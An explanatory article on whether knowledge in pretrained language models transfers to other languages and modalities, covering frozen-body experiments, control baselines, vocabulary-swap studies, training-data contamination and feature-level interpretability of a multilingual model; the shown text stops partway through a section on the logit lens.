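# Whether knowledge in pretrained language models transfers to other languages, images and decision tasks

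## What can carry over from text, and how it is tested

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers train such models on very large collections of writing, often mostly in English. The trained models can answer questions, translate and write code, although their main training consisted only of predicting text. Researchers have also reused them for other languages, photographs, protein sequences, video games and robot arms, which played little or no part in that training. In many of these experiments, researchers kept most of the model unchanged after text training. The results help show how general a language model's knowledge is, but interpreting them correctly requires some vocabulary and care about what a test score can prove.

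### How a pretrained language model works

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. Most English words stay whole because English dominates the training text, while words in other languages tend to be split into several tokens. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, the 12-word German title of a paper by Albert Einstein becomes 27 tokens.

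Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in the model. Training moves the embeddings of related tokens close together, so that "sweet" ends up near "honey" and "candy" and further from "fried".

The embeddings then pass through the transformer body, a stack of a dozen to a hundred or so layers. Each layer does two things. Attention lets tokens exchange information, and a small feedforward network then transforms the numbers for each token separately. In its simplest form, attention replaces the list of numbers for token $i$ with a weighted sum over that token and the ones before it:

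$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the list for token $j$, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1. A weight is large when token $j$ is relevant to token $i$, and the model computes that relevance from their two lists. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this with the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At "it", the largest weights fall on "chicken" and "road", since the pronoun could still refer to either. A layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, each called an attention head. The pattern of numbers inside the model at any stage is its representation of the input.

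The output layer comes last and turns the final list of numbers into one probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the textbook's illustration, the text "so long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33.

Training sets the weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers in all these parts. In next-token training, the model predicts each token of a real text from the tokens before it, and after each batch of text, training adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. In masked-word training, which Google used for *BERT* (2018), the model learns to fill in a random share of hidden tokens from the words on both sides. A pretrained language model is a network that has been trained in either way but not yet adapted to a new task.

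### Four things that "knowledge" can mean

People mean several different things when they ask whether "knowledge" carries over from text. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), a philosophy paper, notes that there is no clear definition of the kind of knowledge these models might acquire. Education research divides knowledge into factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive types, and *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) applies this division to AI systems. Transfer experiments rarely address metacognitive knowledge, such as knowing which strategy tends to work when, but they do address the more basic ability to process a sequence, whatever its subject. This section therefore replaces metacognitive knowledge with that ability and distinguishes four senses of "knowledge".

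Stored facts are statements about particular things, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Researchers often write them as triples of subject, relation and object. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example (Albert Einstein, place of death, Princeton). Factual recall means producing such a fact from the model's weights, without being given text that states it. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) distinguishes factual knowledge, which a model can use in other wordings and contexts, from memorisation, where the model can only reproduce one exact sentence about Paris. A question in another language is a severe test of factual knowledge because none of the original wording is left.

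Concepts and their relations are more general. Roses, dahlias and peonies are all flowers, and "enormous" is further along the same scale as "big". Jurafsky and Martin use both examples to show what a network can learn from predicting the next word. These relations don't involve a particular person or place, so many different sentences support each one, and it could in principle hold in any language or for a photograph of a rose.

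Task skills are ways of using text. A model trained on many question-and-answer lists will follow the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" with an answer rather than another question. This skill is separate from the stored fact that Darwin wrote the book. Another skill is learning from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. If a user writes three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word alone, the model continues with the French for the fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot prompting when the examples spell out a task.

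General sequence processing does not depend on subject matter. The best-studied case is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines by its behaviour on random tokens. If token B followed token A earlier in the sequence and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token's predecessor. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat on the mat" more likely. The rule is the same for any A and B, so it could work on digits, musical notes or joint angles presented as a sequence.

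The boundaries between these senses are blurry. Learning from examples in the prompt looks like a skill, but copying could account for some of it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads, which copy earlier patterns, with heads that compute a compact "function vector" representing the task. Similarly, "the square root of 4 is 2" may be a stored fact in one model and a small calculation in another. The distinction is still important for interpreting transfer results, because a robot controller that benefits from copying heads has gained nothing that depends on what words mean.

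### Keeping the body fixed

In the usual experiment, researchers freeze the body of a pretrained language model, so its weights stay unchanged during training. They attach a small new input layer, a small new output layer, or both, and train only these on the new material. They then measure performance on that material.

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, used this design to test GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, on other modalities (kinds of data, such as images or protein sequences). Their new input layer turns each piece of data, for instance a 4-by-4 patch of pixels, into a list of numbers with the same length as a word embedding. Their new output layer turns the last list from the body into a class label. Both layers are linear, so they can rescale and add up numbers but do little else. Lu and colleagues also trained two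 small sets of existing parameters, those that mark position in the sequence and those that rescale values between layers. For one image task, the trainable parts made up about 0.086% of the network. Their location matters more than their small size, because neither new layer connects one token to another. Any comparison between two patches of an image therefore has to go through attention that text training produced.

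An image can also enter as a prompt. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) built a system named Frozen, in which an image encoder turns a picture into two embeddings. These form an image prefix, placed before the text like two extra words. They trained only the encoder. The error signal from a wrong caption passes back through the language model, without changing it, to the encoder, which learns to produce embeddings that lead the model to better captions. They could then ask the system questions about pictures, although they had trained the encoder only on captions. This is zero-shot transfer, doing a task in a language or medium for which training included no examples of the task.

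The main alternative is fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Fine-tuning is often the practical choice, and many larger systems fine-tune their backbone, the pretrained model at their core. These include vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, and vision-language-action models, which output robot movements. But full fine-tuning gives less clear evidence about transfer. If a fully fine-tuned model recognises handwritten digits, the useful computation may have existed beforehand, or the new data may have created it. When the body is frozen, training can add only what the small new parts can compute.

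When a frozen model fails, the body may lack the ability, or the new input layer may be too crude to put the data into a form the body can process. Failure under freezing is therefore weaker evidence against transfer than success is for it, though success is also weaker evidence than it appears.

### Why a good score is not enough

If the frozen model does well on its new task, the cause could be something other than knowledge from text, such as the architecture, the newly trained part, or cues in the test. Researchers check for this with controls, which are comparison runs that leave out the supposed cause.

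A transformer mixes information between tokens even when its weights are random, and a trained output layer may find something useful in the mixture. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) is partly inspired by work on the hypothesis that many abilities of language models are present before any training. The random-weights control therefore uses the same architecture and trains the same new layers in the same way, but with random values in the frozen body. If it scores as well as the pretrained version, pretraining on text contributed nothing to the score.

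Random weights on the wrong scale can severely impair a network for reasons unrelated to text, which makes it an unfair comparison for a pretrained one. Lu and colleagues therefore added a version whose random weights match the average and spread of the pretrained weights in each layer. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, had a similar problem with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. Its attention calculation omits a standard scaling step, which puts a randomised copy at a disadvantage, so Bektursun included a second random transformer with the step restored. Bektursun also trained a small transformer from scratch on the same tasks to see what a new network can do without layers taken from another model.

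If a pretrained model beats one with random weights, pretraining helped, but the gain may not come from language, since training on almost any sequence might teach a transformer to pass information along. Pretraining on synthetic data can test this. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses sequences generated by a Markov chain, a process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, with 100 symbols and random transition probabilities. These sequences have no grammar, no meaning and no dependence beyond one step, so a transformer trained on them practises only next-symbol prediction. The paper compares it with a Wikipedia-trained transformer on offline reinforcement learning, which is learning to act from recorded behaviour without trying actions during training. If the two do equally well, the content of Wikipedia was not what helped.

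A strong language model can often answer a question about a picture without seeing it. Asked the color of a banana, for example, it can guess yellow. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues controlled for this with a blind baseline, in which they blacked out the images but still trained the encoder so that the system could adapt to the style of the captions. Only the improvement over that baseline counts as evidence that the model uses the image.

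A model that answers factual questions in a new language may have learned the facts from that language's own text. Oji and colleagues continued training an English model on Persian, without freezing any weights, and asked it about facts in Persian. A right answer could come from English, from the Persian text, or from a shallow association, such as one between a Persian-sounding name and an Iranian city. To keep the model from learning the facts in Persian, they deleted sentences from the Persian training text, in one version every sentence that mentioned the subject of a tested fact. Deletion also shrinks the text, so they trained another model on a version with a similar amount of unrelated text removed. They also chose wrong answers that were harder to eliminate by shallow association. For an Iranian's birthplace, the alternatives were other major Iranian cities instead of capitals from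 around the world.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical test, a frozen language model with a trained image encoder gets 1,000 photographs of buildings and has to pick the city where each one stands from four options. Guessing at random would score about 25%. All the scores here are invented.

| Version of the system | Invented score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained body, real images | 62% |
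| Pretrained body, blacked-out images | 41% |
| Body pretrained on synthetic sequences, real images | 38% |
| Body with random weights, real images | 30% |
| Pretrained body, real images, no training caption mentions a tested building | 57% |

Comparing the model's 62% with the 25% expected from guessing would overstate how much carries over from text. The blind version scores 41% from the wording and the options alone, perhaps because famous cities are more often the correct answer, so the pictures account for 21 points. With random weights the model scores 30%, which is about what the architecture and the new encoder achieve alone. Synthetic pretraining raises this to 38%, and 8 points is a plausible gain from general sequence processing. The remaining 24 points depend on pretraining with real text. They overlap with the 21 points from the pictures, so adding the two would count some answers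 twice.

Removing the captions that mention the tested buildings lowers the score by 5 points. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the drop is probably real, but not by a wide margin. It suggests that some of the answers came directly from the encoder's training data.

The remaining score of 57% could still come from either facts or concepts. If the wrong options are cities on other continents, a model can find the right answer just by associating pagodas with East Asia. Suppose the researchers replace them with cities in the same country and the score falls to 48%, while a new blind run on these options gets 29%. The 9 lost points then seem to have come from knowledge of building styles and regions. The 19-point margin over the blind run is much harder to explain without stored facts about individual buildings.

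## An English model fitted with another language's vocabulary

Google's multilingual version of BERT (mBERT) is a single model trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Its developers gave it no translated sentence pairs and no marker for the input language, but it can still apply skills learned in one language to another. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) fine-tuned it on Urdu text with each word labelled by part of speech, such as noun or verb. The model then labelled 91% of the words in a Hindi test correctly, although Urdu uses the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari, which did not appear in the fine-tuning text.

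Pires and colleagues suspected that shared tokens were responsible for mBERT's transfer between languages. Numbers and web addresses look the same in every language, and mBERT has one vocabulary for all of them, so a token such as "2015" has a single embedding that must work in sentences of every language. Training would then pull the words that occur near such tokens into a common region, and the effect would spread to the rest of each vocabulary. Other work supported this explanation. *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (2019) reports a strong correlation between the proportion of tokens that two languages share and how well mBERT transfers between them. In *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, Lample and Conneau (2019) gave all 15 languages of their model, XLM, one vocabulary because earlier research had shown that this helps align the languages' embeddings.

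Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) tested the view that transfer needs a shared vocabulary and joint training on several languages. In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, they built a system with neither.

### The four steps

1. They trained a BERT model on English Wikipedia for 250,000 steps. It learned to fill in hidden words and to judge whether two passages were adjacent in the original text.
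2. They froze the transformer body and gave the model a new vocabulary of 32,000 tokens from a second language. The embeddings of these tokens started as random numbers. For another 250,000 steps, on that language's Wikipedia, only the embeddings changed.
3. They put the English embeddings back, froze them, and fine-tuned the body on an English task with labelled examples.
4. They swapped in the second language's embeddings and ran the test in that language, for which the model had seen no labelled example.

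The two vocabularies share only five special markers, such as the one that stands for a hidden word. The body is frozen while the model learns the second language. It changes in step 3, but only in response to English.

If step 2 works, it is because the frozen layers constrain what the new embeddings can become. Suppose the verb is hidden in the German sentence "Der Hund bellt" ("The dog barks"). The layers learned from English which kinds of word go with "dog", so the easiest way for the embedding of "Hund" to help predict the verb is to resemble the embedding of "dog". Only the frozen layers push the two embeddings together, since the training data doesn't label the words as translations.

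### Inference between sentences

The main test was XNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" implies "A man is making music". Random guessing would get about 33% right. The test has 5,000 items, translated from English into 14 other languages, and the fine-tuning data are entirely in English.

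Artetxe and colleagues compared their system with a BERT model trained jointly on English and the target language from the start, and with an older technique. The older technique trains word vectors for each language separately, rotates one set onto the other so that translations line up, and then trains an English BERT on top of the fixed vectors. The table gives averages over all languages in each test, including English. XQuAD is a question-answering test they built for the same study.

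| System | XNLI (accuracy, %) | XQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| English body, new token embeddings (basic version) | 67.8 | 61.1 |
| + position embeddings for the new language | 69.1 | 56.8 |
| + noise during English fine-tuning | 70.0 | 57.8 |
| + adapters | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| Joint bilingual model, separate vocabularies | 71.1 | 67.0 |
| Joint bilingual model, one vocabulary | 70.4 | 64.9 |
| Joint model of 15 languages, 200,000 tokens | 70.5 | 65.7 |
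| Mapped word vectors | 60.1 | 39.5 |

The basic version scores 3.3 points below the equivalent joint model on XNLI. Two small extensions reduce the gap to 1.1 points. The first learns new position embeddings (lists of numbers that mark where each token stands in the sequence) along with the new vocabulary, whereas the basic version reuses the English ones. The second adds random noise to the English embeddings in step 3, so that the body doesn't adjust too closely to their exact values before it is used with others.

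Artetxe and colleagues trained each system once, so a difference of about a point between two rows is weak evidence. Scores also varied widely around the average. With both extensions, the system scored 75.2% in Spanish but 62.5% in both Swahili and Hindi, and 60.2% in Urdu. Still, it scored far above chance in every language, though the body had learned the task only from English examples.

The bilingual model with separate vocabularies did slightly better than the one with a shared vocabulary, which is evidence against the explanation that transfer comes from shared tokens. Artetxe and colleagues attribute the difference to languages competing for places in a shared vocabulary. In line with this, the joint model of 15 languages scored 65.0 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 70.5 with 200,000.

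Two other 2019 papers reported a similar result using different methods. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues created "Fake-English" by shifting the code of every character in English Wikipedia by a large constant. Fake-English is identical to English except that it shares no characters with any other text. They trained bilingual models on Fake-English plus one other language, fine-tuned them on Fake-English sentence pairs, and tested them on XNLI. Scores were lower than with real English by 1.4 points for Spanish, 0.7 for Russian and 0.5 for Hindi. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues removed all shared tokens from bilingual models, which lowered scores by about one point on average.

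Both groups trained the two languages jointly, so their results leave open what the languages do need to share. Wu and colleagues gave each language its own copy of some layers. In their eight-layer models, separating the bottom three layers lowered XNLI scores by 3.4 points, and separating the bottom six lowered them by 22.6. When they also separated the embeddings, the scores for Russian and Chinese dropped to roughly chance. They also found that a simple linear mapping could align the representations of BERT models trained separately on different languages surprisingly well. If training on English and training on French produce similarly organised layers above the embeddings, it is easier to see why French embeddings can learn to work with an English model's layers.

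The reason mapped word vectors did so much worse is less obvious, since that method also joins an English body to foreign embeddings. Artetxe and colleagues think a mapping between two fixed sets of vectors is too rigid. In their method, the new embeddings adapt to the body over 250,000 training steps of predicting words in context.

The study has no control with random weights in the frozen body, so its XNLI scores alone can't show how much the English pretraining contributed. Later studies that trained whole models from scratch provide part of the missing comparison.

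### Finding answers, word order and failed runs

Artetxe and colleagues worried that models might do well on XNLI by relying on surface cues, since other researchers had found such cues in its English training data. Their own results also made them cautious. Mapped word vectors did best at sorting news documents into four genres, probably because a few keywords are enough to tell the genre.

They therefore hired professional translators to put 240 paragraphs and 1,190 questions from an English question-answering test into ten languages, creating XQuAD. The answer to each question is a stretch of the paragraph, so the model has to relate the question to a longer text and mark where the answer begins and ends. The F1 score measures the overlap between the marked stretch and the correct one. Mapped word vectors fell to 39.5 on XQuAD, while the basic version of the new method reached 61.1 and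 the joint bilingual model scored 67.0.

Attempts to close that gap had mixed results. New position embeddings helped in most languages but failed in Turkish and Hindi, with scores of 16.2 and 19.3. The same pretrained models had done respectably on XNLI, at 66.0% and 61.1%. Embeddings can therefore be good enough for judging how two short sentences relate but not for finding an answer in a paragraph.

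Artetxe and colleagues repaired much of the damage with adapters, small trainable layers inserted between the frozen ones in step 2 so that the model could learn some transformations specific to the new language. The average rose nine points to 66.8, almost level with the joint model. Gains in Turkish and Hindi could explain most of this, since raising just those two languages to mBERT's scores of 55.4 and 59.2 would add about seven points to the average. Chinese rose only from 58.5 to 60.5. The adapters also make the best XQuAD result harder to interpret, because it now depends on processing inside the body that learned from the second language, as well as on the new vocabulary.

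With new position embeddings, step 2 of training occasionally did not converge for Greek, Thai and Swahili, so Artetxe and colleagues ran it three times for these languages and kept the version that did best on XNLI's development set. The adapters mostly helped on XNLI, but not in these three languages or Urdu, all of which have less text to learn from.

Word order is a likely source of difficulty, but it can't be the only one. English puts the verb between subject and object, while Turkish and Hindi put it last. Pires and colleagues found that mBERT's part-of-speech tagging transferred between languages with the English order at 82% accuracy on average, but from those languages to ones with the verb last at only 67%. K and colleagues tested the effect of word order more directly by shuffling words during the pretraining of their bilingual models. With the heaviest shuffling, the XNLI score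 dropped from 70.9 to 62.5 in Spanish and from 59.6 to 43.1 in Hindi. The score for finding names in Hindi text dropped from 62.9 to 2.9. Some transfer remained, which means the models also rely on which words occur together.

The clearest weakness Artetxe and colleagues found was in grammar. They reversed the direction of transfer by training models in other languages and fitting them with English embeddings, then compared these with an ordinary English model. The transferred models came close to the English one at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. But they averaged only 62.7% at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair like "the author laughs" and "the author laugh", against 86.5% for the English model and 50% for guessing. They conclude that syntax transfers less easily than meaning.

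Their detailed results suggest a further cause. One of the "transferred" models started in English. They discarded its embeddings and relearned them from English text with the body frozen. It scored 58.2%, worse than the 73.6% of the model that started in Russian. The English model had no language difference to overcome, so much of its loss must come from fitting new embeddings to a frozen body. A weak grammar score in this design is therefore poor evidence that the body's knowledge of syntax is specific to one language.

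### Better starting points and full retraining

Random numbers are a wasteful start for 32,000 embeddings when the model already has a good one for "dog". Minixhofer, Paischer and Rekabsaz (2021), in *WECHSEL*, used this fact. They take word vectors for English and the target language, align them with the help of a bilingual dictionary, and compute from them how similar each new token $x$ is to each English token $y$. The embedding of $x$ then starts as a weighted average of the embeddings of the ten most similar English tokens:

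$$e_x = \frac{\sum_{y \in J_x} \exp(s_{x,y}/\tau)\; e_y}{\sum_{y \in J_x} \exp(s_{x,y}/\tau)}$$

Here $J_x$ is the set of ten neighbours, $s_{x,y}$ is the similarity and $\tau$ is 0.1. An English token gets about 2.7 times the weight of another whose similarity is 0.1 lower. The embedding for "Hund" might start as mostly that of "dog", with some of "dogs" and "puppy" mixed in.

Minixhofer and colleagues then trained the whole model further on text in the target language. They compared three starting points for RoBERTa, an English model similar to BERT but trained on more text. The scores below are averages over two tasks, sentence inference and finding names in text, after fine-tuning on labelled examples in the target language.

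| Starting point | French: 0 / 25,000 / 250,000 steps | Chinese: 0 / 25,000 / 250,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| English body, embeddings from similar English tokens | 82.59 / 85.95 / 86.65 | 68.01 / 78.13 / 79.44 |
| English body, random embeddings | 65.21 / 74.66 / 86.04 | 58.01 / 63.16 / 78.49 |
| Everything random | 63.25 / 76.63 / 82.29 | 51.09 / 61.59 / 74.86 |

The bottom row is close to the control that Artetxe and colleagues lacked, and it shows that the English body helps. After 250,000 steps, a model with that body and random embeddings leads the model trained from scratch by almost four points in both languages. Starting the embeddings from similar tokens adds little by then, but it makes an enormous difference early in training, which is useful when text or money is short.

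In the middle row, Minixhofer and colleagues kept the body frozen for the first 25,000 steps. At the end of that phase, the French model performed worse than the one trained from scratch. Embeddings that start at random evidently need a long time to fit a frozen body, and Artetxe and colleagues trained theirs for ten times as long. The difference in training time may also be why researchers disagreed at first. Artetxe and colleagues mention concurrent work by Ke Tran, who found that learning embeddings from a random start does not work well.

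Gogoulou, Ekgren and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Monolingual Models*, tested transfer in the opposite direction, from other languages into English, which has good tests. They took BERT models for Swedish, Dutch, Finnish and Arabic, replaced the vocabulary with an English one, and retrained every weight for one pass through English Wikipedia. Each new token started with the embedding of the old token with the same frequency rank, so the fifth most common English token started with the embedding of the fifth most common Swedish one. These starting embeddings carried almost no information about what the English tokens meant. On GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, a model trained from scratch on the same text averaged 72.97, while the transferred models scored between 75.54 and 77.85. Swedish scored highest, but the better of two Arabic models beat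 both Dutch and Finnish, so similarity to English didn't seem to matter much.

This is good evidence that training on one language prepares a model to learn another, but weaker evidence about what transfers. The transferred models had seen far more text in total, up to 77 gigabytes of Arabic before the 13 gigabytes of English, and a model body that had only learned how to attend to useful context would also learn faster. Probing results weakly suggest that more than this transferred. The transferred models were three to four points better than the English one at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but hardly better at representing the grammatical structure of a sentence.

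The embedding-only recipe does poorly on a model already trained on many languages. In *Embedding Structure Matters*, Downey, Blevins and colleagues (2023) replaced the vocabulary of XLM-R, which was trained on about 100 languages, with a smaller one for a single language such as Basque or Armenian. When they froze the body and learned embeddings from a random start, part-of-speech accuracy averaged 59.2%, compared with 86.4% for XLM-R with its original vocabulary. The score for finding names fell from 90.5 to 28.3. Training the body too raised the part-of-speech average only to 72.4%.

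Downey and colleagues think the structure of the embeddings partly explains the failure. In XLM-R, the tokens of different scripts occupy different regions, and within each script the tokens that begin a word lie apart from those that continue one. The frozen body is adapted to input from these regions, which embeddings scattered at random around a single centre don't supply. When the researchers used a method called FOCUS to start each embedding near tokens of similar meaning, the frozen body reached 84.8%. The body was therefore still usable, and the failure came largely from where the embeddings started. An English-only body may be easier to fit because it has fewer such regions. Downey and colleagues also trained for 100,000 steps, less than half as many as Artetxe and colleagues.

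### English-only tuning in larger models

Today's large models rarely need a new vocabulary, because their training text already includes many languages. Researchers now mostly study whether a task learned in English transfers to languages that appeared in the model's pretraining text but not in its task examples. These studies resemble the mBERT experiments more than those that gave an English model another language's vocabulary.

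A model often needs little extra training to work in other languages. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (A, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that learn a small set of vectors from English task examples and place them before the model's input or inside its layers. The study used Llama and Mistral models and covered more than 35 languages. One method, with only 1.23 million trainable numbers, brought consistent improvements on diverse benchmarks. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) summarises earlier findings on instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. In one, 40 non-English instruction-response pairs were enough for a largely English model to follow instructions about as well as models tuned on a single language.

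Some tasks carry over less well. Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, examined three models with eight or nine billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. They tuned each model once on 5,000 English examples of a task and once on 5,000 examples in the target language. Both times they trained only a small set of additions to the model's weights. They then blended the two sets in steps,

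$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{en}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{target}}$$

and measured performance in the target language at each step from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$. A flat line means that English tuning did as well as tuning in the language itself and that the two solutions are close relatives. A dip in the middle, or a steady climb, means that something is missing from the English version.

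The lines were mostly flat for XNLI and XQuAD but not for school mathematics problems, and Lee and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on the task. But the mathematics result comes from only four of the 27 combinations of model and language. In the other 23, tuning in the target language made the model worse than no tuning, so it couldn't serve as a standard. In most of the four, training only the early or only the middle layers on another 500 problems in the target language closed the gap. This suggests that the English-tuned models could do the arithmetic but lacked something fairly specific.

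A task can also depend on what words mean to speakers of a particular language. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes models tuned in English to detect and rewrite harmful content and then tested in other languages. The fully tuned model was worse at classification than the untuned one and did notably poorly on slurs. It was better than the untuned model at rewriting toxic text, partly because the untuned model often translated the text into English without being asked.

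Retraining can also destroy skills that a model already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Toukmaji (2025), in *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?*, compared ways of adapting three large models to five languages with little text. Putting a few examples in the prompt, or translating the test into English, heavily outperformed every method that changed weights, including training new embeddings. Toukmaji attributes this to catastrophic forgetting. Freezing the body of the model guards against such loss. Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues (2024), in *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*, trained small adapter layers for new languages on top of a frozen model. They found that its predictions still took shape mostly in the source language, and that the target language became pronounced only in the very last layers.

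### Foreign text in "English" corpora

All of this assumes that an English model has learned only from English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) tested that assumption in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*. They ran an automatic language detector over the training text of several well-known models and found non-English text in every collection. The proportions are tiny, but the collections are so large that they still contain millions of non-English tokens. RoBERTa's training text was 0.78% non-English, or about 222 million tokens. The web text used to train T5 contained an estimated 406 million.

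The amount of training text in a language also predicts how well a model performs in it. Across languages, the amount in RoBERTa's training text correlated with its part-of-speech tagging accuracy at 0.59 to 0.67, more strongly than similarity to English did. The correlation doesn't show how much the foreign text contributes, since languages with more text on the web differ in other ways too. Blevins and Zettlemoyer argue that the transfer reported for such models isn't really zero-shot, and they name Artetxe and colleagues among those who had not considered the problem. They suggest retraining the models on verified English, but doubt that anyone can filter text that thoroughly at this scale.

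The objection is strongest where researchers apply an "English" model directly to another language, or credit it with an ability that needs both languages at once, such as translation. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) attributes the translation ability of models that were never trained on the task to multilingual text that happened to be in their training data, such as an English sentence followed by its German version.

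The contamination objection is much weaker against Artetxe and colleagues, who trained the body of their model on English Wikipedia. Human editors keep that source fairly clean, and Blevins and Zettlemoyer estimate that it holds under a million foreign tokens among about two billion. The detector found about 201,000 tokens of French, 6,700 of Hindi and 44 of Swahili. Even if these estimates are far off, no model learns Swahili from so little text, but the transferred system judged 62.5% of Swahili sentence pairs correctly. It scored higher on French, at 74.1%. Contamination could explain that gap, but so could the smaller Swahili Wikipedia available in step 2.

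The WECHSEL results started from RoBERTa, whose training data contained more foreign text, but contamination seems a minor factor here too. The detector found about 10 million French tokens in that data and 45,000 Chinese ones, over 200 times fewer. If foreign text explained why the English body helped, French should have gained far more than Chinese, but the lead over training from scratch was 3.75 points in French and 3.63 in Chinese. For Gogoulou and colleagues' results, the concern is instead English text in the Swedish or Arabic collections, which may well contain some, though nobody has measured how much. The question hardly arises for today's large models, because few people would call them English-only.

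### Skills without facts

These experiments are good evidence that task skill is not tied to the language in which a model acquired it. A model body that learned to compare sentences from English examples can compare Spanish or Swahili ones once the model has learned the new vocabulary. The body contributes more than an untrained network could, and what it transfers appears to include relations between meanings as well as general ways of processing a sequence. These test scores don't show whether the model represents a concept in one common form for all languages, which would require measurements of its inner workings.

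XNLI and XQuAD don't test whether stored facts transfer. XNLI supplies both sentences, and in XQuAD the answer is always in the paragraph, so a model could get everything right without knowing facts such as the capital of France. A general-knowledge quiz wouldn't show whether the transplanted model kept its English knowledge either, because its new embeddings could have encoded the answers from the second language's Wikipedia.

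## The same concept in English, French and Chinese inside one model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the same prompts in several languages. They wanted to see whether the model uses the same internal parts for each language. Unlike an English model whose vocabulary has been replaced, Claude had already been trained on English, French and Chinese, so the study concerns sharing within one model, not transfer to a new language.

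A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model, which imitates Claude's feedforward networks with 30 million artificial neurons. Only a few of these are active on any given text, and each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or a request for an antonym. The researchers call these artificial neurons features and label each one by reading the passages that activate it.

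For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of the active features and how strongly each one raised or lowered the others. The graph describes the replacement model, which is an imperfect copy of Claude. They therefore checked it by changing the features' activity in Claude itself and testing whether the answer changed as expected from the graph.

### The opposite of "small"

In the main prompts, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in each language. Each prompt stopped at an opening quotation mark, so the next word should be "large" or its French or Chinese equivalent. The steps in the graphs were much the same in all three languages.

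1. At the word for "small", features for small size become active, whichever language the word belongs to.
2. At the end of the prompt, in the middle layers, antonym features become active. Together with the size features, they lead to features for largeness.
3. Separately, features in the first few layers track the language of the text, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French.
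4. Near the output, the largeness features and the language features together favour the right word in the right language.

The meaning of the answer comes mostly from shared features. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. But only 10 were influential enough to stay in all three graphs after the researchers removed the minor ones, so the same features did not matter equally in every language. The graphs also miss part of the mechanism, because the antonym features seem to work by changing which tokens the attention heads draw on, and the method takes attention as given.

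Lindsey and colleagues then changed one part of the computation at a time. They suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features from an English prompt, and Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Next they replaced the size features with heat features, again from an English prompt, and Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Finally, they replaced the early language features with those of another language, and Claude gave the same answer in that language.

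The first two swaps are the best evidence for sharing, because features from English text had the intended effect in French and Chinese. If Claude had a separate antonym mechanism for each language, English synonym features should have had no useful effect in a Chinese sentence. However, the synonym swap worked only when the features were unnaturally active. It began to work at about four times their normal activity, and the researchers used six times. The prompts are also a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

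A broader test used paragraphs on many topics, with translations into French and Chinese. For each paragraph and its translation, the researchers recorded the sets of features $A$ and $B$ that were active anywhere in the text and computed the overlap:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two translations of a paragraph each activate 100 features and share 50, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or a third. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to a language, while those in the middle layers were shared much more. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The increase over the smaller model was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs that don't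 share an alphabet. With only two models, though, the comparison can't separate the effect of size from other differences, such as training data.

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

Before this study, most of the evidence came from a simpler method, the logit lens. It applies the model's output layer early, to the representation after some middle layer $\ell$:

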